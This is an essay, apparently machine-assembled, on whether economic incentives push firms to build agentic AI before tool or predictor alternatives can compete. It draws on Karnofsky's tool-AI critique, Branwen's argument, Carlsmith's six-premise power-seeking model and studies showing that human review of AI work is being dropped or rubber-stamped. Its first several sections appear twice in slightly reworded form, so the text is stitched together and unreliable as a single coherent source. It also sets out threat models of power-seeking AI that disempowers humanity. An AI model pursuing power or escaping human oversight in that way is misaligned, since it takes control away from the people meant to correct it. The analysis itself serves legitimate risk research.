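# Economic incentives and whether agentic AI is built before its alternatives can compete

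## What the claim says and which systems it compares

Many arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe include a claim about economics. In these arguments, the danger comes from systems that make plans and act on them, and that might end up working against the people who built them. Companies could instead build AI that answers questions and drafts plans but leaves every decision to a person, which looks much safer. The economic claim is that companies will build the systems that act because those earn more, and will do so before the safer kinds are good enough to replace them in the market.

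*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers, states the claim confidently, attributing the move from tools to agents to "inexorable economic incentives rather than deliberate choice". *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, says in one sentence that companies are pushing agents forward quickly because capable agents are profitable. Such brief treatment is common. The research group AI Impacts keeps a wiki of arguments about AI risk, and its page *How large are economic incentives for agentic AI over tool AI?* gives no figure, only one sentence saying that systems with preferences will probably often be more commercially desirable than tools. Whether "often" is enough to support the risk argument depends on which systems are compared and how strong a claim the argument needs.

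An *agent*, or agentic AI, is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards an objective without a person approving each one. *Tool AI* gives information or proposals and leaves the decision and the action to a person. A *human in the loop* is someone who must approve or act on a system's work before it takes effect. An alternative to an agent is *competitive* if it can do the same job at a total cost that buyers will accept instead of the agent's. Total cost includes the price of the software and the costs of delay, checking and errors.

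### Two dates for each task

The claim holds for a given task if an agent becomes worth deploying before a non-agentic system, together with whatever people it needs, can do the same job at an acceptable total cost.

An example with invented figures shows what can change the date at which each kind of system becomes competitive. A company handles refund requests with a tool that recommends a decision on each one for 10 cents. A clerk paid $30 an hour spends six minutes checking each recommendation, so a request costs $3.10. An agent that decides and pays out by itself costs 50 cents per request to run, but each wrong decision costs the company $400. If the clerk catches every mistake, the agent is cheaper only if it gets fewer than 6.5 requests in a thousand wrong. If its developers reduce that rate to five in a thousand, a request costs $2.50 with the agent, and the company has a reason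 to switch to it. If somebody then improves the tool's display so that the clerk needs only four minutes, the cost with the tool falls to $2.10, and the company has a reason to switch back.

A tool that has been in use for years can still lose the race if an agent undercuts it and the tool takes a long time to catch up. The length of the gap matters at least as much as the order. If alternatives catch up within months, few firms will have rebuilt their work around agents by then. If they need ten years, most of the firms that wanted to will have done so. Both the order and the gap also vary by industry. Agents could win in software and lose in medicine, where errors do more harm and a doctor may have to sign off anyway.

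The claim has two versions that are easy to confuse. The *weak claim* is that some useful agents are built and sold before the alternatives can compete with them. The *strong claim* is that the same holds for planners that outperform the best people at important work and understand what gaining power would bring. An agent that books travel or repairs software is enough to make the weak claim true. The argument for catastrophe depends on the strong claim, because a travel-booking agent couldn't take control. Evidence for the weak claim is relevant to the strong one because it shows that buyers will pay for autonomy. But it doesn't show whether they will still prefer agents when the systems are far more capable and the alternatives have improved too.

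### Tools that display and agents that execute

The contrast between tool and agent owes much to *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique Holden Karnofsky published in 2012 when he was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The Singularity Institute was a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI more intelligent than people, and Karnofsky objected that it assumed such an AI would be an agent.

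Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The software considers several routes, scores each by such things as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting and look at another. Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two short programs that both begin by calculating the action *A* that would maximise some quantity *P*, given a fixed set of data *D*. The tool then explains to the user what *A* is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions also score well, while the agent executes *A*. He argued that such a tool has no reason to trick its user, because its instructions don't tell it to bring *P* about. It may still misread a question and rank the wrong option first.

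He thought such a tool should be the default picture of very capable AI, since practically all software at the time could run as one. IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in what he called agent mode, but it could just as well have listed its candidate answers with a score beside each. He answered the objection that a tool would have to gather data, which is a kind of acting, by saying that it could work with the data it had and recommend what to collect next.

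Karnofsky also responded to an early form of the economic claim. Some people had told him that developers would choose agents anyway, to gain power quickly and outrun other teams. He answered that anyone who did so would be ignoring ordinary caution out of "shortsighted greed", and that the remedy was security against such people. His answer addresses reckless programmers, but not a firm that has tested an agent and buys it because it is cheaper than a tool plus a clerk. The essayist Gwern Branwen later pressed this point, arguing that customers want a task done rather than advice on how to do it.

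Karnofsky's argument also has a technical difficulty, because it relies on the calculating step being separate from the executing step, so that a programmer can leave the second one out. He was describing programs whose steps people write. Developers of neural networks instead train a system until it performs well, and that system may not contain a separate scoring step that they could detach. They can still decide whether to give the finished system a bank account or only a screen on which to display its results. The distinction between displaying and executing therefore describes how people deploy a system well, but is less accurate about what happens inside it.

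Sources draw the line between tools and agents in different places. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a tool as carrying out a specific instruction, such as sending an email, and an agent as pursuing an outcome, such as raising customer satisfaction. Karnofsky's test would not class the email software as a tool, because it executes an action. Sending an email and raising customer satisfaction differ in the breadth of the assignment, which is a matter of degree. Being *goal-directed*, or acting to bring about certain outcomes across varied circumstances, is also a matter of degree, ranging from finishing one assigned task to pursuing an open-ended aim. Critics object that arguments about risk switch between different meanings of the term.

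### Planners that understand power

The strong claim needs a more exact description of the dangerous kind of system. The most widely used description in this debate comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It describes *APS* (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems.

A system has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. It need not be good at everything.

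*Agentic planning* means making and executing plans, based on models of the world, in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith's central example is a person planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it. The Go-playing program AlphaGo qualifies, and as far as he can tell, various self-driving cars do too. Thermostats do not qualify, and neither does a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request, unless it produces the plan as a means to some objective of its own. The definition does not require a goal that lasts beyond the current task, a formula that the system maximises, or a single unified program. A system that can only answer questions may count, if it plans its answers in the relevant way.

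A system has *strategic awareness* if the models it uses to plan are broad enough to represent the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the physical world. As a rough test, it could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use those predictions in planning. AlphaGo fails this test because it models only the game of Go.

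A system can count as agentic under Karnofsky's distinction but not under Carlsmith's, or the reverse. A self-driving car executes its plans with no person approving each turn, but it is far from being an APS system. A very capable question-answering system might only display its results, as Karnofsky wanted, and still be an agentic planner internally. Developers could therefore avoid the danger either by having a person decide whether to act on the system's output or by building a system that does not plan strategically, and a buyer might accept one of these but not the other.

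Two rivals to the general agent come up most in this debate:

- *AI services* are Eric Drexler's picture of many bounded systems, each doing one kind of task, which together cover what a general agent could do. A firm would buy its research, design and forecasting as separate products, with no one system in charge of the whole.
- *Predictors* are systems trained to explain and forecast and not to pursue goals; Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI is one. A person would ask such a system what each option would probably lead to, and then choose.

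On Carlsmith's account, neither a set of services nor a predictor is safe by definition. Services joined together could form an APS system even if none of them is one alone, and a predictor might turn out to plan.

### The place of the claim in the argument for catastrophe

Carlsmith splits the argument that existential catastrophe will occur by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

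| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in such ways and do damage on the order of $1 trillion or more | 65% |
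| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

He gives the first two premises a joint probability of 52%, and all six about 5%. In May 2022 he raised the estimate for all six to more than 10%. He asks readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result for all six ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

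The economic claim is premise 2, to which Carlsmith assigns 80%. If his other original figures stay fixed, raising this to 100% would lift the total from roughly 5% to a little over 6%, while cutting it to 40% would halve the total. His remaining 20% goes mainly to the possibility that planning combined with strategic awareness is less useful than it looks, so that collections of specialised systems, or networks that do not plan in the relevant sense, do the work instead. These alternatives would then be "basically the only game in town", but he expects them to matter a great deal even if premise 2 is true.

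Carlsmith's 80% is the probability that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems at a time when they are feasible. Premise 2 could therefore be false even if many companies were selling agents. A commenter on the August 2025 LessWrong forum post *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate* misread the figure as the probability that anyone would even try to build agentic AI, which is a weaker claim, and cited it as absurdly low.

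Carlsmith uses the word "incentive" more widely than most economists would. If people will pay well for tables, and the only or cheapest way to make them is from flammable wood, then in his sense there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even if every customer would pay as much or more for one that did not burn. In the same way, there can be an incentive to build APS systems that no customer has asked for.

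This means premise 2 covers three ways that planning systems could come about. The most direct is that buyers want the planning itself, because running a company or a series of experiments seems to require planning in a complicated world. The second is that the cheapest way to automate many jobs with little training data may be to train one general planner with a broad picture of the world, then adapt it to each job. The third is that planning may appear as a by-product when developers train a system hard enough, even on a task like predicting text. *Will advanced AI be agentic?*, by AI Impacts, lists unintended products of training as a separate reason to expect goal-directed systems. That classification seems clearer to me, since a developer who gets a planner by accident is not responding to demand for one.

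## What the claim says and which systems it compares

Many arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe are about systems that make plans and act on them, and that might end up working against the people who built them. An AI that answers questions and drafts plans but leaves every decision to a person looks safer. To explain why companies wouldn't just build that kind, these arguments make an economic claim. They say that companies will build the systems that act because those earn more, and will do so before the safer kinds are good enough to replace them in the market.

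*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers, states the claim confidently, attributing the move from tools to agents to "inexorable economic incentives rather than deliberate choice". *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, says in one sentence that companies are pushing agents forward quickly because capable agents are profitable. The research group AI Impacts keeps a wiki of arguments about AI risk. Its page *How large are economic incentives for agentic AI over tool AI?* gives no figure and says only that systems with preferences will probably often be more commercially desirable than tools. Whether "often" is enough to support the risk argument depends on which systems are compared and how strong a claim the argument requires.

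An *agent*, or agentic AI, is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards an objective without a person approving each one. *Tool AI* gives information or proposals and leaves the decision and the action to a person. A *human in the loop* is a person who must approve or act on a system's work before it takes effect. An alternative to an agent is *competitive* if it can do the same job at a total cost that buyers will accept instead of the agent's. Total cost includes the price of the software and the costs of delay, checking and errors.

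### Two dates for each task

The claim holds for a given task if an agent becomes worth deploying before a non-agentic system, together with whatever people it needs, can do the same job at an acceptable total cost.

Some invented figures show what moves the dates. A company handles refund requests. Its tool reads each request and recommends a decision for 10 cents, and a clerk on $30 an hour spends six minutes checking the recommendation, so each request costs $3.10. An agent that decides and pays out by itself costs 50 cents per request to run, but each wrong decision costs the company $400. If the clerk catches every mistake, the agent is cheaper only if it gets fewer than 6.5 requests in a thousand wrong. Suppose its developers reduce the error rate to five in a thousand. Each request then costs $2.50 with the agent, which is less than with the tool. If the tool's display is later improved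 so that the clerk needs only four minutes, the cost with the tool falls to $2.10, and the company has a reason to switch back.

A tool that has been in use for years can still lose to an agent that undercuts it, if the tool takes a long time to catch up. The length of that gap matters at least as much as which system becomes competitive first. If alternatives catch up within months, few firms will have rebuilt their work around agents, but if they take ten years, most of the firms that wanted to will have done so. The timing will also differ between industries. Agents could become competitive before the alternatives in software but after them in medicine, where errors do more harm and a doctor may have to sign off anyway.

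The claim has two versions that are easily confused. The *weak claim* is that developers build and sell some useful agents before the alternatives can compete with them. The *strong claim* is that the same holds for planners that outperform the best people at important work and understand what gaining power would bring. An agent that books travel or repairs software is enough to make the weak claim true, but the argument for catastrophe depends on the strong claim, because a travel-booking agent could not take control. Evidence for the weak claim is relevant to the strong one because it shows that buyers will pay for autonomy. It does not show whether they will still prefer agents when the systems are far more capable and the alternatives have improved too.

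### Tools that display and agents that execute

The contrast between tool and agent comes in large part from Holden Karnofsky's 2012 critique *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which he published while co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The Singularity Institute was a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI more intelligent than people. Karnofsky objected that it assumed such an AI would be an agent.

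Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores several routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change a setting and look at another. He described the difference between a tool and an agent using two short programs. Both first calculate the action *A* that would maximise a quantity *P*, given data *D*. The tool then presents the result in a form that a person can use, including what *A* is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions also score well. The agent executes *A*. Karnofsky argued that such a tool has no reason to trick its user, because its instructions don't tell it to bring *P* about. It may still misread a question and rank the wrong option first.

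He thought that a tool of this kind should be the default picture of very capable AI, since practically all existing software could run as one. IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in what he called agent mode, but it could instead have listed its candidate answers with a score beside each. He answered the objection that a tool would have to gather data, which is a kind of acting, by saying that it could take its existing data as given and recommend what to collect next.

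Karnofsky also responded to an early form of the economic claim. Some people had told him that developers would choose agents anyway, to gain power quickly and outrun other teams. He answered that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed", and that the remedy was security against such people. His answer addresses a reckless programmer, but not a firm that has tested its agent and buys it, as it would any other machine, because it costs less than a tool plus a clerk. The essayist Gwern Branwen later pressed this point, arguing that buyers want the work done more than they want advice about how to do it.

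Karnofsky's argument also faces a technical difficulty, because it relies on the calculating step being separate from the executing step, so that a programmer can leave out the second. He was describing programs whose steps people write. Developers of neural networks instead train a system until it performs well, and they may not find a scoring step inside it that they could detach. They can still decide whether to give the finished system access to a bank account or only let it display results on a screen. The distinction between displaying and executing therefore describes how people deploy a system well, but describes its internal workings less accurately.

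Sources draw the line between tools and agents in different places. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a tool carries out a specific instruction, such as sending an email, while an agent pursues an outcome, such as raising customer satisfaction. By Karnofsky's test, software that sends the email would already count as an agent, because it executes an action. Sending an email and raising customer satisfaction differ in how broad the assignment is, which is a matter of degree. Being *goal-directed* means behaving so as to bring about certain outcomes across varied circumstances. This too can range from finishing one assigned task to pursuing an open-ended aim, and critics object that arguments about risk shift between several meanings of the term.

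### Planners that understand power

The strong claim needs a more exact description of the dangerous kind of system. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) describes *APS* (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems.

A system has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power in today's world, even if it is not good at everything. These tasks include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy.

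*Agentic planning* means making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. Carlsmith's central example is a person planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, also counts, and so do various self-driving cars, as far as he can tell. Thermostats do not count, and neither does a language model that writes a business plan just because someone asked for one, unless it produces the plan as a means to some objective. The definition does not require a goal that lasts beyond the current task, a formula that the system maximises, or a single unified program. A system that can only answer questions may count if it plans its answers in the relevant way.

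A system has *strategic awareness* if the models it plans with are broad enough to represent the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the physical world. A rough test is whether the system could predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and would use that knowledge in planning. AlphaGo fails this test because it models only the game of Go.

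Karnofsky's distinction is independent of Carlsmith's. A self-driving car executes its plans without a person approving each turn, but it is far from being an APS system. A very capable question-answering system might only display its results, as Karnofsky wanted, and still be an agentic planner internally. Having a person decide whether to carry out a system's plans is therefore one way to reduce the danger, and building a system that does not plan strategically is another. A buyer might accept one and refuse the other.

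Two rivals to the general agent take the second way:

- *AI services* are Eric Drexler's picture of many bounded systems, each doing one kind of task, which together cover what a general agent could do. A firm would buy its research, design and forecasting as separate products, with no one system in charge of the whole.
- *Predictors* are systems trained to explain and forecast and not to pursue goals; Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI is one. A person would ask such a system what each option would probably lead to, and then choose.

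Under Carlsmith's definitions, either alternative could still count as an APS system. Several services could together form one even if no single service is one, and a predictor might turn out to plan.

### The place of the claim in the argument for catastrophe

Carlsmith sets out the case for existential catastrophe by 2070 in six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

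| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in such ways and together do more than about $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
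| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The first two premises have a combined probability of 52%, and all six have a combined probability of about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. He asks readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. When he used low and high probabilities for the premises, the combined estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

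The economic claim is premise 2, to which Carlsmith assigns 80%. If the other original figures stay fixed, raising this to 100% would lift the total from roughly 5% to a little over 6%, while cutting it to 40% would halve the total. The remaining 20% mainly covers the possibility that planning combined with strategic awareness proves less useful than it looks, so that collections of specialised systems, or networks that do not plan in the relevant sense, do the work instead. In that case, these alternatives would be "basically the only game in town". Carlsmith expects them to play a key role in the economy even if premise 2 is true.

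A commenter on *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, an August 2025 LessWrong post, criticized the 80% as an absurdly low probability that anyone would even try to build agentic AI. This misreading replaces the strong claim with the weak one. Carlsmith's figure is for whether there will be strong incentives to build APS systems, given that they are feasible. Premise 2 could be false even if many companies were selling agents.

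Unlike the race between two dates, Premise 2 ignores the order of events. As worded, it would be true even if firms first wanted APS systems long after other machines had brought *full automation*, the point at which machines can do every job better and more cheaply than people. By then people would have very capable non-agentic help in dealing with APS systems, so the order affects the risk.

Carlsmith uses the word "incentive" broadly. If people will pay well for tables, and flammable wood is the only or cheapest material for them, then in his sense there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even if every customer would pay as much or more for one that did not burn. Similarly, there can be an incentive to build APS systems that no customer has asked for.

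This lets premise 2 cover three routes to systems that plan. The most direct is that buyers want planning itself, because running a company or a series of experiments seems to require it. The second is that the cheapest way to automate many jobs with little training data may be to train one general planner with a broad picture of the world and then adapt it to each job. The third is that planning may appear as a by-product when developers train a system hard enough on a harmless-seeming task such as predicting text. *Will advanced AI be agentic?*, from AI Impacts, lists this third route as a separate reason to expect goal-directed systems. It is probably clearer to separate it, since a developer who gets a planner by accident is not responding to demand for one.

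A good alternative would also affect the routes differently. The incentive to make flammable tables disappears once somebody can make fire-resistant ones at the same price, but people who buy firewood want something that burns. If APS systems are like the tables, a cheap enough service or predictor removes the reason to build them, but if they are like firewood, a substitute has to deliver the results of strategic planning without the planning, which is much harder.

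Carlsmith puts most weight on usefulness. He says he would take substantial comfort from learning that APS systems were not uniquely useful. He is also wary of his own intuitions here, because he thinks inferences such as "people plan when they do this task, so a machine must plan to do it as well" have a poor record. For example, self-driving cars in 2021 had little broad understanding of what was going on, though one might have expected automated driving to need it.

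## Why removing the human from the loop pays

A tool can produce a recommendation in seconds, but if someone then has to read and approve it, the work moves at that person's pace and the firm pays a wage on top of the software bill. Gwern Branwen based the first half of his essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* on this observation. In the second half, he argued separately that systems which act also learn and reason better. He expected buyers to systematically prefer agents to tools unless the agents were "considerably worse".

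### The slowest step

Branwen relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering for how much a whole process gains when part of it gets faster. Let *p* be the share of the original time that goes on steps a machine takes over, and let *s* be how many times faster the machine does them. Then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The steps that people keep still take 1 − *p* of the original time, so the overall speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − *p*), however large *s* becomes.

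His example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a person overseeing the program accounts for half the delay in each decision, *p* is 0.5. Making the program ten times faster speeds up the whole process 1.8 times, making it a hundred times faster gives 1.98, and nothing will get it past 2. If checking takes only 10% of the original time and a machine does everything else, the cap is 10. (Branwen gets one application slightly wrong. He writes that eliminating a step which takes 10% of the time raises output by at most 10%, but the law gives 11%.)

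The gain from removing the person grows as the machine gets faster. Suppose human checking takes 10% of the job's original time and a machine does the rest ten times faster than people. The job then takes 19% of its original time, 10 points for the check and 9 for the machine, so dropping the check would make it about twice as fast. With a machine a hundred times faster than people, the job takes 10.9%, and dropping the check would make it about twelve times as fast. This is why Branwen thinks a firm may eventually replace the person even with an AI that is worse in many respects, if it is fast or cheap enough.

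Amdahl's law describes how long one job takes, though, and many buyers don't care much about that. A trading firm does, because a rival can take the trade first. An insurer with a week to answer each claim can have more reviewers work in parallel, so it pays their wages but loses no business. But employers can't always find enough reviewers. Branwen describes the US Air Force struggling to recruit and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and he saw signs that operational pressure was leading those it had to approve decisions without properly checking them.

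### When the person makes the result worse

A slow reviewer who catches mistakes may still be worth paying for, but Branwen argues that this contribution can shrink to nothing and then turn negative. His best example is advanced chess, in which each player works with a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. From the late 1990s into the early 2000s, players below grandmaster level let the program do most of the play and still added a great deal by choosing among its suggestions. By around 2007, on his account, teams increasingly won because the opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong move. After that, the human contribution was mostly preparing openings before the game.

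Chess is an unusually clean case because few jobs have such fixed rules and clear results. Branwen also suggests that airline pilots may no longer add to safety, since human error causes most accidents. That example is weaker because accident records leave out the accidents that pilots prevented. His point about skill probably applies more widely. People who mostly approve a machine's choices get less practice at making their own, as with drivers who follow satellite navigation, so they become worse at catching the errors that remain.

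### A break-even calculation

Suppose an agent saves a firm $40 of review per task and costs $5 more in computing than the tool it replaces, so the firm gains $35 per task before counting errors. Suppose the agent also gets 2 more tasks in a hundred wrong than the tool and reviewer do together. On average, the extra errors cost the firm 0.02 times the cost of one error for each task, so the agent saves money as long as an error costs less than $35 / 0.02, or $1,750.

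| Situation | The agent pays if an error costs less than |
|---|---|
| Starting figures | $1,750 |
| Extra errors fall from 2 to 0.2 in a hundred | $17,500 |
| Review costs $10 instead of $40 | $250 |
| Waiting for the review costs the firm another $20 | $2,750 |

Tools therefore keep the work where errors are expensive, checking is cheap and nobody is in a hurry. The amount of such work shrinks quickly as agents become more reliable, because the limit on what an error can cost before a person is worth keeping rises tenfold whenever the extra errors fall tenfold. All the work whose errors cost between $1,750 and $17,500 then moves to agents, even if the agent's price and the harm from each error stay the same. If the person has started to make the result worse, as in late advanced chess, the extra errors are negative and there is no limit.

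An agent's average performance can mislead a firm, because one flaw may produce the same mistake in thousands of transactions before anyone notices, while a careless clerk usually gets one file wrong at a time. Branwen lists correlated failures, fear of rare disasters and legal regulation among the things that may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but adds that "the pressure will always be there".

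The $5 for computing may also be far too low for long tasks. The forum post *On Economics of A(S)I Agents* models an agent that is equally likely to fail at every point in a task. Its chance of finishing falls exponentially with the length of the task, so the cost per success, including failed attempts, rises exponentially, while a person's cost rises only in proportion to length. An agent that finishes one-hour tasks half the time needs an average of two attempts per success, but 32 for a five-hour task, and something has to recognise the 31 failures. An update to the post uses a different failure pattern, under which costs rise more slowly but still steeply.

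The most important factor in this model is the length of task the agent can complete half the time. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns of extinction from AI, cites measurements by the research organisation METR showing that performance on long tasks has grown exponentially. If that continues, the task length at which an agent becomes too expensive will keep increasing.

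### What checking costs

Measurements suggest that human review takes up much of the time AI could otherwise save. OpenAI's test *GDPval* (2025) compares AI models with industry experts on the quality, speed and cost of real work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses GDPval's figures to calculate how much faster the work gets if someone reviews every draft. An expert takes 404 minutes to do a task, and assessing a finished piece takes 109 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from August 2025, produces a draft in about 4.5 minutes, about ninety times faster than the expert.

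Review removes most of that advantage. If bad drafts took no time to fix, drafting and review together would take 113.5 minutes, 3.56 times faster than the expert. If the expert instead redid every task in which graders did not rate GPT-5's draft above the expert's own, which was 61% of tasks, the speedup would fall to 1.12 times. Later models write better drafts, which raises the lower figure. But unless review became faster, even an instant, flawless model could not raise the speedup above 3.7 times. A firm that trusted the drafts enough to skip review would get the full ninety-fold speedup.

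These bounds are rough because the calculation uses graders' time as a proxy for a manager's and assumes that review catches every bad draft.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The technology chief measured output in merged pull requests, which are code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go in. By April 2026, pull requests had reached 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

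The company mostly routed work around its human reviewers. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at around half. AI-written changes that people reviewed took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging than other changes of similar size.

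The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but many defects never lead to a reversal, and the reversal rate is a poor measure of how hard the code will be to maintain. The company also put no limit on AI spending and had many new projects, so its experience may not be typical. Its monthly spending on the main coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Even so, the case is an example of the incentive in an ordinary business. The company set a target for merged changes regardless of who had read them, and when code arrived faster than people could read it, they read less of it.

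Amdahl's law also suggests that automation will not stop at writing code. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), writing and testing code makes up roughly 25–35% of software work, and the rest is review, debugging, meetings, documentation and working out what the customer needs. Even if writing and testing code took no time, the whole job would go only 1.3 to 1.5 times faster. A firm that wants a larger speedup has to automate some of the other work too.

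*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents a general model of the same tension. Cheaper computing and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task. The cost of verifying the result falls more slowly, or even rises, because it depends on scarce experts and on how long mistakes take to show. The model predicts that firms will deploy unverified work rather than wait. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI reviewers did part of the missing verification, a possibility that the model's starkest version leaves out. This may well be the more common outcome, and it still takes the person out of the loop even though the work gets checked.

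### What the checker adds

The break-even limit also depends on how many errors a person removes, and experiments suggest this may be fewer than one might expect. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 measurements from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations, or 0.20 after leaving out unusual experiments.

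"The better of the two" is sometimes the person, so a firm can't use this average to decide whether to drop its reviewer. In an earlier analysis of 106 experiments, mostly on older kinds of AI, the three researchers split the results by whether the person or the AI was better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives the figures. Where the person was better, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than the person alone. Where the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes one decision task in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, the person alone 55%, and the two together 69%.

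A firm could easily misread a result like that. If it gives its staff the tool and compares their accuracy before and after, it sees a rise from 55% to 69% and calls the tool a success. Unless it also tests the AI alone, it won't learn that the AI is four points more accurate without the staff. Researchers often skip that test too. Only 171 of the 1,955 measurements in *AutoAnalysis* include a figure for the AI alone.

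Results vary a lot around the averages, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn against applying the averages to any particular job. AI agents did the searching and data extraction for the new analysis, and the researchers made small checks. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the experiments can't show that dividing the work was the cause. Still, the two analyses share almost no studies, and their results are in the same direction.

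People do catch some errors that AI misses. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that the AI was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of items, but simply combining their judgements improved on the AI alone by only 0.4 percentage points. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and also found considerable room for improvement. But people given AI assistance corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose.

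In the break-even example, a reviewer who removes 0.4 errors in a hundred is worth paying only when an error costs more than $8,750, while one who removed all 8.9 would be worth paying whenever an error cost more than about $390. These figures are illustrations, because judging test items differs from reviewing a firm's work. But they suggest that a better way of directing people to the cases where the AI is wrong could make tools competitive again for a good deal of work, and that nobody has yet found a reliable one. Until then, a rule requiring a person to sign off may provide only false assurance, which *READY or Not* (2026) notes is a danger when reviewers cannot do the checking.

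### Delegates that search and bargain

Some tasks aren't worth delegating to an agent if a person has to supervise them. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) examines agents that search, negotiate and pay on behalf of a person or a company. People who want a gas grill at a good price don't enjoy watching software compile prices. They will therefore use an agent that decides better than they would, or one that decides about as well, or even somewhat worse, for much less effort.

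Shahidi and colleagues expect delegates to be adopted first where people already hire human agents or rely on large matching platforms, as in property and job search. A family that buys a house once a decade faces professionals who deal in houses every day, and a delegate could draw on the experience of millions of sales. They also expect delegates to take on tasks that people would never have attempted. Tools can hardly compete for those tasks because a tool still takes its user's time. If finding a slightly cheaper supplier is worth $3 to someone, it isn't worth ten minutes of their attention.

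A buyer can use a delegate and still make the final decision. Someone whose delegate haggles with forty car dealers would lose the benefit by reading every message, but could approve the final purchase in a minute and keep nearly all of it. Demand for delegates is therefore good evidence that people will pay to have a long series of small steps handled without them, but weaker evidence that they want to give up the decision that commits their money.

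A delegate also has to know what its user wants. A home seller mostly cares about price and speed, which are easy to state. A buyer may want natural light or a nearby park without having put it into words, and Shahidi and colleagues expect slower adoption where such preferences are numerous. They are unsure how much people will pay for delegates, and expect trouble over who is to blame when one fails. Delegates can also make a market worse even when each user gains. For example, applying for jobs has become so easy that many employers report several times more applications than in earlier years, which probably gives them a reason to automate hiring too.

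### Work that needs a plan

A firm can save wages and avoid delay by letting a system act, but that doesn't explain why it would want a system with a broad understanding of the world. A trading program, Branwen's clearest case for removing the person, needs to understand little beyond its market. The strong claim depends more on Carlsmith's argument from usefulness.

Carlsmith starts from what people want done, such as selling a profitable product, running a successful experiment or achieving a military goal. The setting is often complicated and unfamiliar, with few chances for trial and error, so it helps a great deal to choose actions using a model of what each would lead to. The same is true of many smaller jobs within the task, such as gathering information or allocating a budget. He thinks a system that couldn't plan this way would be severely limited. Strategic awareness is useful for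 similar reasons, since anyone pursuing a business or political aim has to understand other people and recognise which kinds of power are available. A buyer who wants help with such an aim therefore has a reason to want a system that can do the same.

Keeping a person in the loop doesn't remove the demand for agentic AI, because even a system that only makes predictions may make better ones if it plans what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow.

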